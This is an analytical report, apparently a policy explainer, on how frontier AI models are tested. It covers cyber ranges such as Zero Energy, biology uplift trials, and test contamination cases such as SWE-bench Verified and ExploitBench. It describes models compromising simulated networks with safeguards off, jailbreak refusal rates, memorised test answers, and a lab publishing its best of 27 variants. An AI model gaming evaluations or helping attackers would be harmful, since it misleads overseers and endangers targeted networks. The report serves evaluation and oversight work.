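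Models given the same token limit can cost very different amounts to run. A run of 100 million tokens on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 71 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one Opus run. Irregular therefore proposes measuring cost per success, the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If ten runs cost $85 each and three succeed, each success costs about $283.

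The harness can matter as much as the budget. Booz Allen, an American defence contractor, tried 18 models on a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a cheap harness then closed the gap between Mythos and the other models. The original ranking applied to those models with the tools they had at the time, so a government that used it to decide which models needed attention would have missed several. AISI also acknowledges that it cannot precisely separate its harness's contribution from the model's.

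METR (2026) accepts a single score when extra spending hardly changes it, but says the measure has to account for spending when it makes a large difference. A tester can publish the score at several budgets, along with the tools and the limits on time and attempts. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, readers should treat it as a minimum.

### Zero Energy

By spring 2026, The Last Ones was becoming too easy. AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the American security company SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, helped review the design. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the range's fictional company, which does sensitive commercial research and divides its network into corporate, management and research areas. Its protections include single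 sign-on, a dedicated workstation for administrators and software that looks for malicious activity on individual machines.

The biggest change was that AISI did not plant a route through the network. It gave the models one goal, to obtain an administrator's credential for the research area, and no hints. This made the range more realistic but the scoring cruder, because without a planned sequence of steps AISI could not measure progress the way it did on The Last Ones.

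AISI published the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that finished; an unrelated technical problem cut the twelfth short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median run for GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, while the median run for GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments to test them and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

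AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before its release, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Twelve runs of that length would not fit into four days one after another, so AISI must have run some at the same time. An institute that expects short periods of access needs enough computing capacity to do this.

Three conditions limit what the result proves. First, OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, as is usual in capability testing, whereas the public uses a version that refuses many such requests. In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to get round these safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, though a determined attacker can try more than once.

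The network also had no security team to investigate alerts or shut the attacker out, although automated protection was running. Even the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, which might have given a good team time to intervene if it had noticed the attack.

A misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. They could reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines, though they still had no login credentials. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's description of this position as "assumed compromise". The result therefore shows that the models can take over a fairly well-protected network once they can reach its internal systems, but not that they can get in from outside. The error probably does not explain why the Astra models succeeded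 where GPT-5.6 Sol failed, since the fault was in the range itself.

Smaller departures from normal practice also made the range easier. AISI had turned off a set of Windows protections, including one for stored credentials, because they did not work well in the simulation. The machines also lacked the security updates issued from September 2026 onwards. But the models had no internet access, and AISI thinks a better harness, a larger budget or a human guide could have improved their performance. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI regards the results as a minimum.

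AISI said the results supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber capability. Under OpenAI's definition, a model qualifies if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. Zero Energy is evidence mainly for the second criterion.

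The strength of that evidence depends on what "hardened" means. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular reports that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets in its tests on real software and devices. Zero Energy followed many good security practices, but its network was small, had no human defenders, and was much less protected than the most secure systems in the world, so both findings can be true.

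### How quickly a range stops separating models

AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the models "blew through" its new tests the first time AISI ran them. Five months of work produced a cyber range that separated GPT-5.6 Sol from the Astra models but could not show which of the two Astra models was more likely to succeed.

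A range can still tell evaluators something at that point. GPT-6.2 Astra took about a third as long as its predecessor and cost about two-fifths as much, which matters to an attacker with limited money. But time and cost do not show how much harder the network could have been before the model failed. The isolated tasks have the same problem, because Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest ones every time, even with the 2.5-million-token limit.

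Irregular's results suggest that a test stays useful for longer if its difficulty extends well beyond what current models can do. On Irregular's isolated challenges, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% both in simulated network attacks and in finding and exploiting flaws. GPT-5.6 Sol had already scored 94% and 85%, so there was little room for improvement. On FrontierCyber, Irregular's hardest set, Sol solved 34 of the 226 challenges and Astra solved 86, but neither solved any in the "Elite" group.

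FrontierCyber uses current commercial and open-source products with no planted flaws, which makes it harder and more realistic. GPT-6 Astra found several previously unknown flaws, including one in a widely used database system, and Irregular had to report them to the people responsible for the software. The challenge changes once they fix a flaw, so Irregular compared the two models on the same snapshot of the test.

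Executive Order 14409 bases a legal category on a cyber test, the NSA's classified benchmark. If every new model passes such a test, the government can no longer use it to focus its limited attention on the most dangerous ones. The institute needs to start building the next range before models solve the current one, and to keep some unsolved tasks in reserve.

### From the range to a defended network

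To harm a real victim with a model that succeeds on a range, an attacker must still obtain the model without effective safeguards, get into the victim's network, avoid the defenders or act faster than they do, and then do something harmful with the access. Zero Energy tested the middle part of this process.

Safeguards are likely to be a temporary obstacle. Companies can monitor and ban users of models that run on their own servers, but not users of models anyone can download. AISI found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. The NCSC expects open models with abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027. That forecast assumes the gap stays about the same, which AISI says is uncertain.

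Getting in may also be easier than the setup error suggests. In November 2026, the FBI warned that criminals were using ARTEX, an open-source framework that uses a language model to plan and carry out attacks. Fastly's *Defending Against ARTEX and Agentic Offensive Frameworks* reports that some intrusions reached privileged access in under three hours. Security chiefs who discussed the attacks said the intruders got in through forgotten systems, leaked keys and other neglected openings. Fastly sells protection against such attacks and so has a reason to stress the danger, but the FBI's warning is evidence that AI-driven attacks already work outside the lab.

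The greatest uncertainty is how a model would perform against active defenders. On a range, it can try many things that would set off alarms in a monitored company, where a human team could disconnect machines or change passwords during an attack. On Irregular's evasion tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 52%, about the same as its predecessor's 51%, though its ability to break into systems had improved much more. These results cover only one company's set of tasks, but they are a good reason not to assume that success on Zero Energy would carry over to a closely watched network.

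But many real networks are not closely watched. Zero Energy had no forgotten old machines and no employees who might click on a bad link. Unusually, it also had no cloud services, which could help or hinder an attacker. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said it might be more secure than many companies' networks. He cautioned that the result did not prove that AI could reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

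The range results seem to be a strong warning for organisations with weak security and little monitoring, but a much weaker guide to what would happen at a bank with a security team on duty all night. AISI also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, although a person working with a model is the most ordinary kind of attack.

AISI plans to strengthen the isolation between parts of Zero Energy and to test models from two starting points, one outside the network and one inside. This would let AISI measure a model's ability to break into the network separately from its ability to take it over. To learn how models perform against defended networks, AISI would also need to add a security team to the range and record how often and how quickly the team catches the model, and how much damage the model has done by then.

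## Testing whether a model helps someone misuse biology

Testers can build a network to see whether a model can hack it, but they can't responsibly make a dangerous pathogen to see how much a model helps, so they use indirect tests for biology. They check what the model knows, whether it can work out why an experiment failed and what it can do with biological software. They also compare the work of people who have the model with the work of people who don't.

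Every test that stands in for a real attack leaves out part of what an attacker would have to do. Even the largest public laboratory trial gave its participants a laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention.

### Questions about knowledge and failed experiments

Question sets are the easiest tests to repeat, since a tester can put the same questions to each new model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has two private sets, one for biology and one for chemistry, each with more than 280 open-ended questions on subjects such as experiment design and laboratory technique. People with PhDs or similar experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. Models overtook the biology experts in early 2024, and by 2025 the best scored up to 60% higher than the experts'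 38%, or about 61%.

Comparing a model with the average expert on a broad set of questions gives the model an advantage, because no biologist works in every field the questions cover. The Virology Capabilities Test, which the American nonprofit SecureBio released in 2025, is a fairer comparison because experts answered questions from their own specialties. Its questions cover troubleshooting experiments, which people usually learn in the laboratory rather than from a textbook, and exclude explicitly hazardous material. About three dozen leading experts averaged 22%, while the latest models scored between 55% and 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. OpenAI's o3 had already outscored 94% of the virologists in early 2025, METR (2026) reported.

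Scores on this test are not always comparable. Hindustan Times reports that it has 322 questions, but the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a full set of 279 and uses only the 107 that do not require images. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports a score of around 52% for the best models, a little below the newspaper's range. Anyone comparing two models needs to check that both answered the same questions.

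AISI has its own troubleshooting questions, on which biology experts scored 44%. By late 2025, every frontier model it tested did better than the experts, and the best scored about 83%. Another set includes photographs, such as one of a dish of bacterial colonies, and words the questions as a novice might. Models first beat experts on that set in mid-2025. Other language models mark many of the answers, and AISI says that checking the quality of this automatic marking is still a major part of its work.

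In the United States, CAISSI's partnership with the company Scale AI has produced a chemistry test called DualChem. Scale released the set of 600 questions in October 2026, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The best of roughly 30 models answered about 67% correctly. DualChem also tests whether models hold back when a question could serve a harmful purpose, and they usually answered even when they had recognised the possible danger.

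In all these tests, somebody has already noticed the problem, picked out the relevant details and described them in the right terms. A novice in a laboratory may not realise that anything has gone wrong.

### Writing protocols and using biological software

In longer tasks, the model has to produce something a scientist could use. One of AISI's tasks is to write a protocol, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. Automatic markers score it out of 10, and a score below 5 means at least one essential part is missing. AISI had laboratories test some of the protocols to check that the scores matched what happened in practice. Models began to write feasible protocols in late 2024. A feasible protocol is better evidence than a correct answer to a question, but it does not show whether a beginner could follow the instructions.

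In one of AISI's agent tasks, the model uses web search and biological software to design a plasmid, a small circular piece of DNA commonly used in genetic engineering. In the easier version, the model is told which database entries to fetch, while in the harder version it has to work out which ones it needs. By late 2025, models could often find the right sequences in the harder version too, but they struggled to complete the whole design and sometimes put the pieces in the wrong order. Even so, AISI thought models might cut this work from weeks to days. The tests end with a computer file, so they don't cover what happens when someone tries to build the design.

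Some of the most capable biological software tools are specialised AI models, and their developers may limit who can use them. In October 2026, AISI published a test of whether coding agents could rebuild such tools from limited published information. If they can, restricting access to the originals gives less protection. AISI also examined open-weight protein models whose developers had removed dangerous material from the training data. The filtering was effective, but someone might undo it by training the models further.

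*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* reports that in Anthropic's tests, Mythos did better than three-quarters of the human participants on a biological design task. Anthropic treated this result as an early indicator of a dangerous capability, necessary but not sufficient to show that the model had it.

### Comparing people with and without a model

In an uplift study, the comparison group normally has internet access, since an attacker would too. AISI asked non-experts to write a protocol for recovering a virus from genetic material. The odds of writing a feasible one were 4.7 times as high for people with frontier models as for people with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Because this figure compares odds rather than probabilities, a 20% success rate in the internet group, for example, would imply a rate of about 54% in the group with models, not 94%.

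*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) covers a wider range of computer work. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) and did better on seven of eight sets of tasks. They also beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post, points out that this large multiple comes from low accuracy rates, about 5% without models and 17% with them. Both descriptions are fair, but the percentages better show how often novices got the right answer.

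The models alone often outscored the novices who used them. The novices didn't get the full benefit of the models because they asked poor questions, or rejected good answers and accepted bad ones. A capable model can therefore be of limited use to a beginner, at least until the beginner learns when to trust it.

Neither study required anyone to do laboratory work. Studies that did were very small until recently. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two from 2025, with eight and ten participants.

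### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest laboratory trial so far, which took place in Massachusetts between June and August 2025. The nonprofit Active Site recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' experience of the relevant techniques. A statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and had their safety filters switched off.

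Participants spent 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks on tasks that together resemble reconstructing a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a harmless virus that researchers use to carry genes into cells. Both groups received safety training and a lesson in using models, but no other instruction. The staff who assessed the results did not know which participants had used a model.

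The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). The first rate is 0.79 times the second, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore consistent with models cutting a novice's chances by about three-quarters or raising them from 6.6% to about 17%.

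Other measures mostly favoured the models. In cell culture, 69% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Those with models also succeeded about six days sooner. At 21 of the 22 steps tracked across the tasks, more people with models than without reached the step. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers combined the tasks and estimated that models made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so this result is also compatible with no benefit.

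Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes that the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". That seems right for the models of the time, but the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Its designers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to finish, but so few people finished in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing.

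### Why high scores did not produce more successful novices

One explanation is that the question sets don't test the part novices find hardest. Experts write the questions, and an expert using a model can ask for exactly what is missing and notice when the reply makes no sense, which the novices in the trial often could not do. Between the second week and the eighth, people with models came to think them less helpful, while people without them increasingly believed that models would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, and 40% of those with models never uploaded a picture to them.

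The models also gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks for the DNA task. It found that only 29 people in the model group had used both the right materials and a suitable method in their last attempt. The original analysis had counted 56 as having requested the right materials, but many of them had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. Only 12 people in the group completed the task, so the original count gave a success rate of 21% at the laboratory stage and made laboratory skill look like the main obstacle. Measured against the 29, the rate was 41%.

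That 41% may be too high as an estimate for everyone, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Still, the reanalysis changes what the trial implies about future models, because newer models can correct mistaken advice much more easily than poor laboratory technique. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the mistakes and coped better with poorly written requests.

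There is disagreement over how much a lack of laboratory skill protects against misuse. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that people learn laboratory work as they learn surgery or plumbing, by practising under someone skilled. Even moving a small amount of liquid accurately can take a student more than 50 attempts. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) reply in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills, so inexperience is a weak safeguard.

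The trial's results partly support each side. The researchers had expected cell culture to be difficult without a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed it. However, 17 of the 29 people who had chosen the right materials and method for the DNA task still failed. The need for hands-on skill seems to be a real obstacle at some steps and a weak one at others, so it is risky to rely on it across a whole process.

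AISI's own laboratory studies sound more worrying. AISI reports that novices with a model can succeed at hard tasks, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. But the *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives no success rate for a comparison group, so readers cannot tell how much of this success the model caused. Heavier users may also have done better because they were more persistent. In the Active Site trial, heavy users did no better than light ones at cell culture, the only task with enough successes for the researchers to check this.

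Novices may also be the wrong people to study. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with some university training in biology could gain more, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. A model might also help an expert move into a neighbouring field. We can infer little about either group from the Active Site result. Both are harder to recruit than novices, and success is harder to define for them if the work is new.

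### What a larger trial could settle

Suppose a government runs a new trial with 100 people in each group. Twenty succeed with the internet alone and 30 succeed with the model, so the model group's success rate is 10 percentage points higher.

To estimate how far chance could have moved the 10-point difference, the tester calculates its standard error, which is √(0.2 × 0.8/100 + 0.3 × 0.7/100), or about 6.1 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 12 points on either side, so the 95% interval runs from about minus 2 to plus 22 points. Newspapers could accurately report either that the trial found no significant effect or that 50% more people succeeded with the model.

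This trial was unlikely to give a clear answer. If the true effect is 10 points, a trial of this size has only about a 38% chance of producing a statistically significant result. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 290 people in each group, nearly four times as many as Active Site had.

A safety decision also depends on whether the trial can rule out a dangerously large effect. Suppose officials had agreed beforehand that a rise of 15 points would call for stronger safeguards. The interval reaches 22, so the trial cannot rule out such a rise, and officials would be wrong to treat "no significant effect" as a finding of safety. Even with 290 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would run from 3 to 17. Officials would then know that the model helps, but not whether it helps by as much as 15 points.

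A tester with a limited budget can learn more from the same number of people by recording how far each one gets, as Active Site did, instead of counting only those who finish. A pilot can also show whether the tasks are so hard that almost everyone will fail. But even a smaller trial can be slow. METR reports that setting up Active Site's trial took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running.

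### Deciding when nobody can rule out the risk

Until about 2025, developers could use a low score to rule out danger, because a model that knew less than an expert about every relevant subject was unlikely to give a novice an expert's abilities. Once models outscored experts, developers lost their main evidence that a novice could not make a weapon with a model's help, although the high scores did not prove that this was possible.

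In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google added safeguards because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training misuse biology. They did so without waiting for a trial to demonstrate harm. Filters also refuse some legitimate scientists. One of the people who ran the Active Site trial argues in the METR post for building safeguards early anyway, because good filters take months to develop and early use gives companies time to reduce mistaken refusals.

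Trial results can still change how worried people are. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 biosecurity specialists, virologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group would finish the core tasks. Virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, at 30% and 40%. After respondents saw the results, their median estimate of the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that causes at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

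The researchers also asked people to estimate the outbreak risk if a later trial found success rates of 5% without models and 25% with them. The median estimate rose to 0.7%. If such an outbreak killed 100,000 people, an increase from 0.3% to 0.7% would mean 400 more expected deaths in that year, which helps explain why a government might act on a small probability. But the middle half of the estimates in the first survey ran from 0.005% to 1%, so the calculation can help organise disagreement but cannot measure the danger precisely.

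Developers should need more evidence for release decisions that are harder to reverse. METR proposes testing each new model with question sets and running a full trial about twice a year to check what those scores mean in practice. If a trial later shows more risk than the scores suggested, a company can still tighten the safeguards on a closed model, but not on one that people have already downloaded. The same ambiguous result could therefore justify releasing a closed model with strong safeguards while delaying an open-weight one.

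In either case, the developer and the government should write down in advance what action each result will lead to. A rule might require stronger safeguards whenever the upper end of the interval exceeds an agreed limit, even if the lower end is below zero. Setting the rule in advance makes it harder for a company to dismiss an unfavorable result, and for officials to demand more after a reassuring one. Using the upper end also gives the company a reason to pay for larger trials, because more participants narrow the interval.

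Governments can also act outside the model. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the think tank RAND recommends a combination of limits on access to AI tools, screening of the materials an attacker would need, detection of misuse, and deterrence. In autumn 2026, Britain set up an AI Biosecurity Lab to speed up medical research and prevent AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The government is providing £100 million. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models AISI tests, have committed up to £200 million, so the lab will need clear rules about who decides what it studies and publishes.

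## Publishing the method while keeping the test items secret

AISI has published the size of its biology and chemistry question sets, the subjects they cover and how people with PhDs scored on them, but not the questions. CAISI does much the same with some of its tests. Readers need to know how a tester got a result before they can rely on it, but a test loses its value once models or their developers have seen the items.

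### Why an item may need to stay secret

Contamination can happen without bad intent, because developers train models on huge amounts of web text that may include a published question and its answer. The risk is greatest for items with a fixed answer, such as exam questions, coding problems from public projects and hacking challenges for which people post walkthroughs. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites Xu and colleagues, who found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of the 31 models they examined in 2024. Later work by Schaeffer and colleagues found that leaks inflate the scores of larger models more, so leaks are a particular problem for frontier testing. Uplift studies are less exposed because participants still have to carry out the task.

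Developers can also tune a model to a test without seeing the answers, by training it on similar tasks or by trying many versions and reporting only the best. Trask and colleagues mention a frontier lab that tried 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and published the top scorer. Picking the top scorer raises the published score even if all the variants are equally good. In that case, if each score has a standard error of 2 points and the errors are independent, the best of 27 will be about 4 points too high on average. Tuning threatens any test whose result matters to a company, including cyber ranges. Keeping the items secret helps, but the tester also has to limit how often a developer can take the test and see its score.

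Information hazard justifies secrecy for fewer items. A working jailbreak, an unpatched software flaw or a question about recovering a dangerous virus could help someone cause harm, but a hacking challenge set on an invented website or a question about growing harmless cells usually could not.

How long a test item should stay secret depends on why it was withheld. Testers can release an item withheld because of contamination or tuning as soon as it goes out of use. They can release one that reveals a software flaw once the maintainers have fixed the flaw and users have had time to update, but one that contains a dangerous laboratory protocol may have to stay secret permanently. Testers should record the reason for secrecy when they write each item, because otherwise an institute could call every item hazardous and never have to publish any of them.

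### How leaked items inflate a score

Suppose a test has 200 items, and a model can solve 40% of such items without having seen them. Sixty of the items have leaked into its training data, and it answers 95% of those correctly. It gets 57 of the 60 leaked items and 56 of the other 140 right, so it scores 113 out of 200, or 56.5% instead of 40%.

The tester has to score the two groups separately to find 95% on one and 40% on the other, because the combined score of 56.5% does not look suspicious. The standard error of the difference is about 5 points, so chance cannot explain a gap of 55.

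NIST's AI 800-3 report distinguishes a model's accuracy on one fixed set of items from its accuracy on the wider population of similar items. In this example, 56.5% is the correct figure for the fixed set but a badly wrong one for the wider population, which is usually what a government cares about.

A tester rarely knows which items have leaked, but can write new ones. On 100 new items of the same difficulty, the model would score about 40%. The 95% interval for the gap between its old and new scores would run from about 5 to 28 points, so the tester would know that the old score was too high but not by how much. The tester would also have roughly a one-in-five chance of missing the problem altogether.

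Leaks also make models look more alike. With the same 60 items leaked, a stronger model whose true score is 80% would score 84.5%. The measured gap between the two models would be 28 points instead of 40. A government watching for a sudden jump in ability would therefore underestimate it.

These comparisons only work if both groups of items are equally hard, which is likely if the set is split at random before anyone uses it. Old public items and new ones may differ in difficulty, as the ExploitBench case below illustrates.

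### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was one of the most widely quoted tests of coding ability. OpenAI released its 500 problems in August 2024, each based on a bug reported and fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the bug report and the old code, and must write a fix that passes hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on it that February and advised other developers to stop too.

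The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to the problems themselves. It chose 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. Some working fixes failed because the hidden tests required details missing from the problem description, such as a particular function name. Other tests checked for features the model had not been told to add.

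That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the full set. If nobody could solve any of them honestly, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The best models were already close to that.

Some models had solved problems that should have been almost impossible, including 31 solved by GPT-5.2. The hidden tests for one problem required a parameter called "edit_only", which the task did not specify, and GPT-5.2's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only its ID.

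OpenAI showed that models had memorised some items, but it did not measure how many points this added to their scores. It also criticised the benchmark for its faulty tests, and either problem would be enough to make small differences between the top scores meaningless. Epoch AI, an independent research group, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

CAISI still used SWE-bench Verified in its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, but alongside a private coding test called PortBench. It reported that four models scored between 73% and 81% on the public test and between 41% and 78% on the private one. DeepSeek's score fell from 74% to 44%, which doesn't by itself show that DeepSeek had trained on the public items. The score of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini fell about as much, from 73% to 41%, and PortBench may be harder, since it sets a different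 task, translating software tools from one programming language to another.

### ExploitBench

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests models on 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, all reported in 2024 or later. The model receives a description of each flaw and the patch that fixed it, and tries to turn the flaw into a working attack. Lee and Brumley put the code, the test environments and the public models' transcripts online. Anyone can therefore check their results, but the items could also end up in any developer's training data.

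OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench without its production safeguards, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI was concerned about contamination, so it also built a version from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed more recently, which it labels June–August 2026. On that version, Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%.

Astra's fall of 61 points may partly reflect memorised answers, but harder items could also explain it. The newer version requires attacks that work on official releases of Chrome as well as on V8. OpenAI warns that some of the 20 flaws may not permit a full attack under the test's conditions, so a score of 100% may be impossible. A limit of 300 turns also lowered Sol's score, and Sol reached 11.5% in runs that hit fewer limits. With only 20 flaws in the test, the chance selection of easier or harder ones could move Astra's score by about 20 points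 either way, which is too little to explain the whole fall.

To separate memorisation from difficulty, a tester could time human experts on a sample from each version. Giving both versions to a model whose training ended before 2024 would be faster, and any difference in its scores would reflect the items' difficulty, because it could not have memorised either set. But a model that old would probably fail nearly everything, which would make the results less informative.

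Astra's lead over Sol holds however this question is settled. Astra did much better than Sol on the recent flaws and found two that nobody had known about. Besides Astra's large gain on FrontierCyber, Irregular found that average success on a separate set, CyScenarioBench, rose from 27% for Sol to 59% for Astra. A government that wants to know how Astra would handle a flaw disclosed last week should still start from the 39%, whatever the reason for the gap.

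### What a tester can publish

Most of what readers need in order to interpret a score reveals no answers. A reasonable division looks like this:

| Part of the test | Publish | Withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Threat model and the abilities the test measures | Intelligence about real attackers |
| Items | Types of task, number, difficulty, samples and retired items | Items still in use or in reserve, and hazardous items even after retirement |
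| Scoring | Scoring rules and human baselines | Answers, reference solutions and hidden checks |
| Set-up | Model version, tools, budget, number of runs and software | Passwords and any key that generates items |
| Results | Scores, error bars and known limitations | Transcripts that reveal current items, and weaknesses nobody has fixed |

The Last Ones, a UK AI Security Institute cyber range, shows how much a tester can disclose without telling a model which password opens which machine. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that the model must steal data from a protected internal database, that the 32 steps form nine milestones, and that the results come from five runs of up to 100 million tokens each. It also names the standard hacking tools available to the model. The institute's report on Claude Mythos Preview added that performance was still improving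 at the 100-million-token limit.

CAISI's report on DeepSeek V4 does the same for PortBench, a private test. It gives the token budgets, names the agent software and includes a margin of error for each model's overall rating. CAISI also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it had set up the model correctly. DeepSeek's own figures put V4 roughly level with American models about two months old, while CAISI's put it about eight months behind. CAISI committed to its set of tests in advance, so it could not drop the ones on which V4 did well. It could still have chosen tests on which it expected Chinese models to struggle, and outsiders cannot inspect PortBench to check whether it did.

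The software that runs a test is safe to publish because it need not contain any test items. AISI released its testing software, Inspect, in May 2024. Inspect gives a model its tasks and tools, scores the results and keeps a detailed log. A companion collection offers more than 200 ready-made public tests. According to the AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*, the evaluation group Apollo Research abandoned its own software after trying Inspect for three months, and METR built its testing platform on Inspect. CAISI used Inspect's standard agent to test DeepSeek V4. The playbook itself describes the infrastructure around a test, including how to isolate untrusted code and record calls to developers' models.

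The AI Security Institute also released Inspect Cyber, a common format for hacking tests, because differences in how people built the tests made results hard to reproduce. With shared software, two institutes can run different secret items under the same conditions, and outsiders can check that software for mistakes without seeing the secret items.

Publishing the method has some drawbacks, because developers can train for the types of task it describes and a familiar format may help a model recognise that it is taking a test. Such training makes the score misleading if the model improves only on the test, but not if it gets better at the whole type of task, since it has then become more capable.

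The AI Safety Institute said in February 2024 that it would publish only selected results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive or national security information. Those categories are broad enough to cover an embarrassing score, which none of the reasons for hiding an item would justify withholding. (The American voluntary scheme of 2026 went further and kept the rules of its framework secret as well as the items.)

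### Splitting, replacing and marking items

The simplest protection is to divide the items at random into a public part, which shows developers the format, and a private part, which produces the official score. *MedPhysBench* (2026), a test of medical physics, works this way. Anyone can run the public part, but developers must ask the maintainers to run the private part, which has 1,200 items. A program generates those items from a secret key, so if they leak, the maintainers can change the key and generate a new set. This takes little work for calculations, where a program can vary the numbers, but it would not produce another cyber range like Zero Energy.

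NIST has adopted test data that developers cannot see for a wider evaluation programme. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, the programme began in July 2026 with models that interpret images and video in quantum science, genomics and public safety.

Testers can also inflate a score by accident, even if nothing has leaked. If they try many prompts on the same items, they will eventually find one that happens to suit those items. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends splitting the items into three groups that do not overlap: a handful for exploring, 70–80% for improving the prompts and settings, and 20–30% for the final score. On a small test, this makes the final score much less precise. With 200 items, only 40 to 60 would count towards it, and a result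 of 40% would have a margin of error of 12 to 15 percentage points either way.

Testers also need to replace items, because each use gives them another chance to leak. According to Ghanem, AISI commissioned its own hacking challenges before it adapted public ones. Testers can also build items from new events. *X.js* (2026) turns newly published security advisories into tests, and has 1,159 working attacks on 965 JavaScript packages. A model cannot have learned about a flaw in training if the flaw was first disclosed after training ended.

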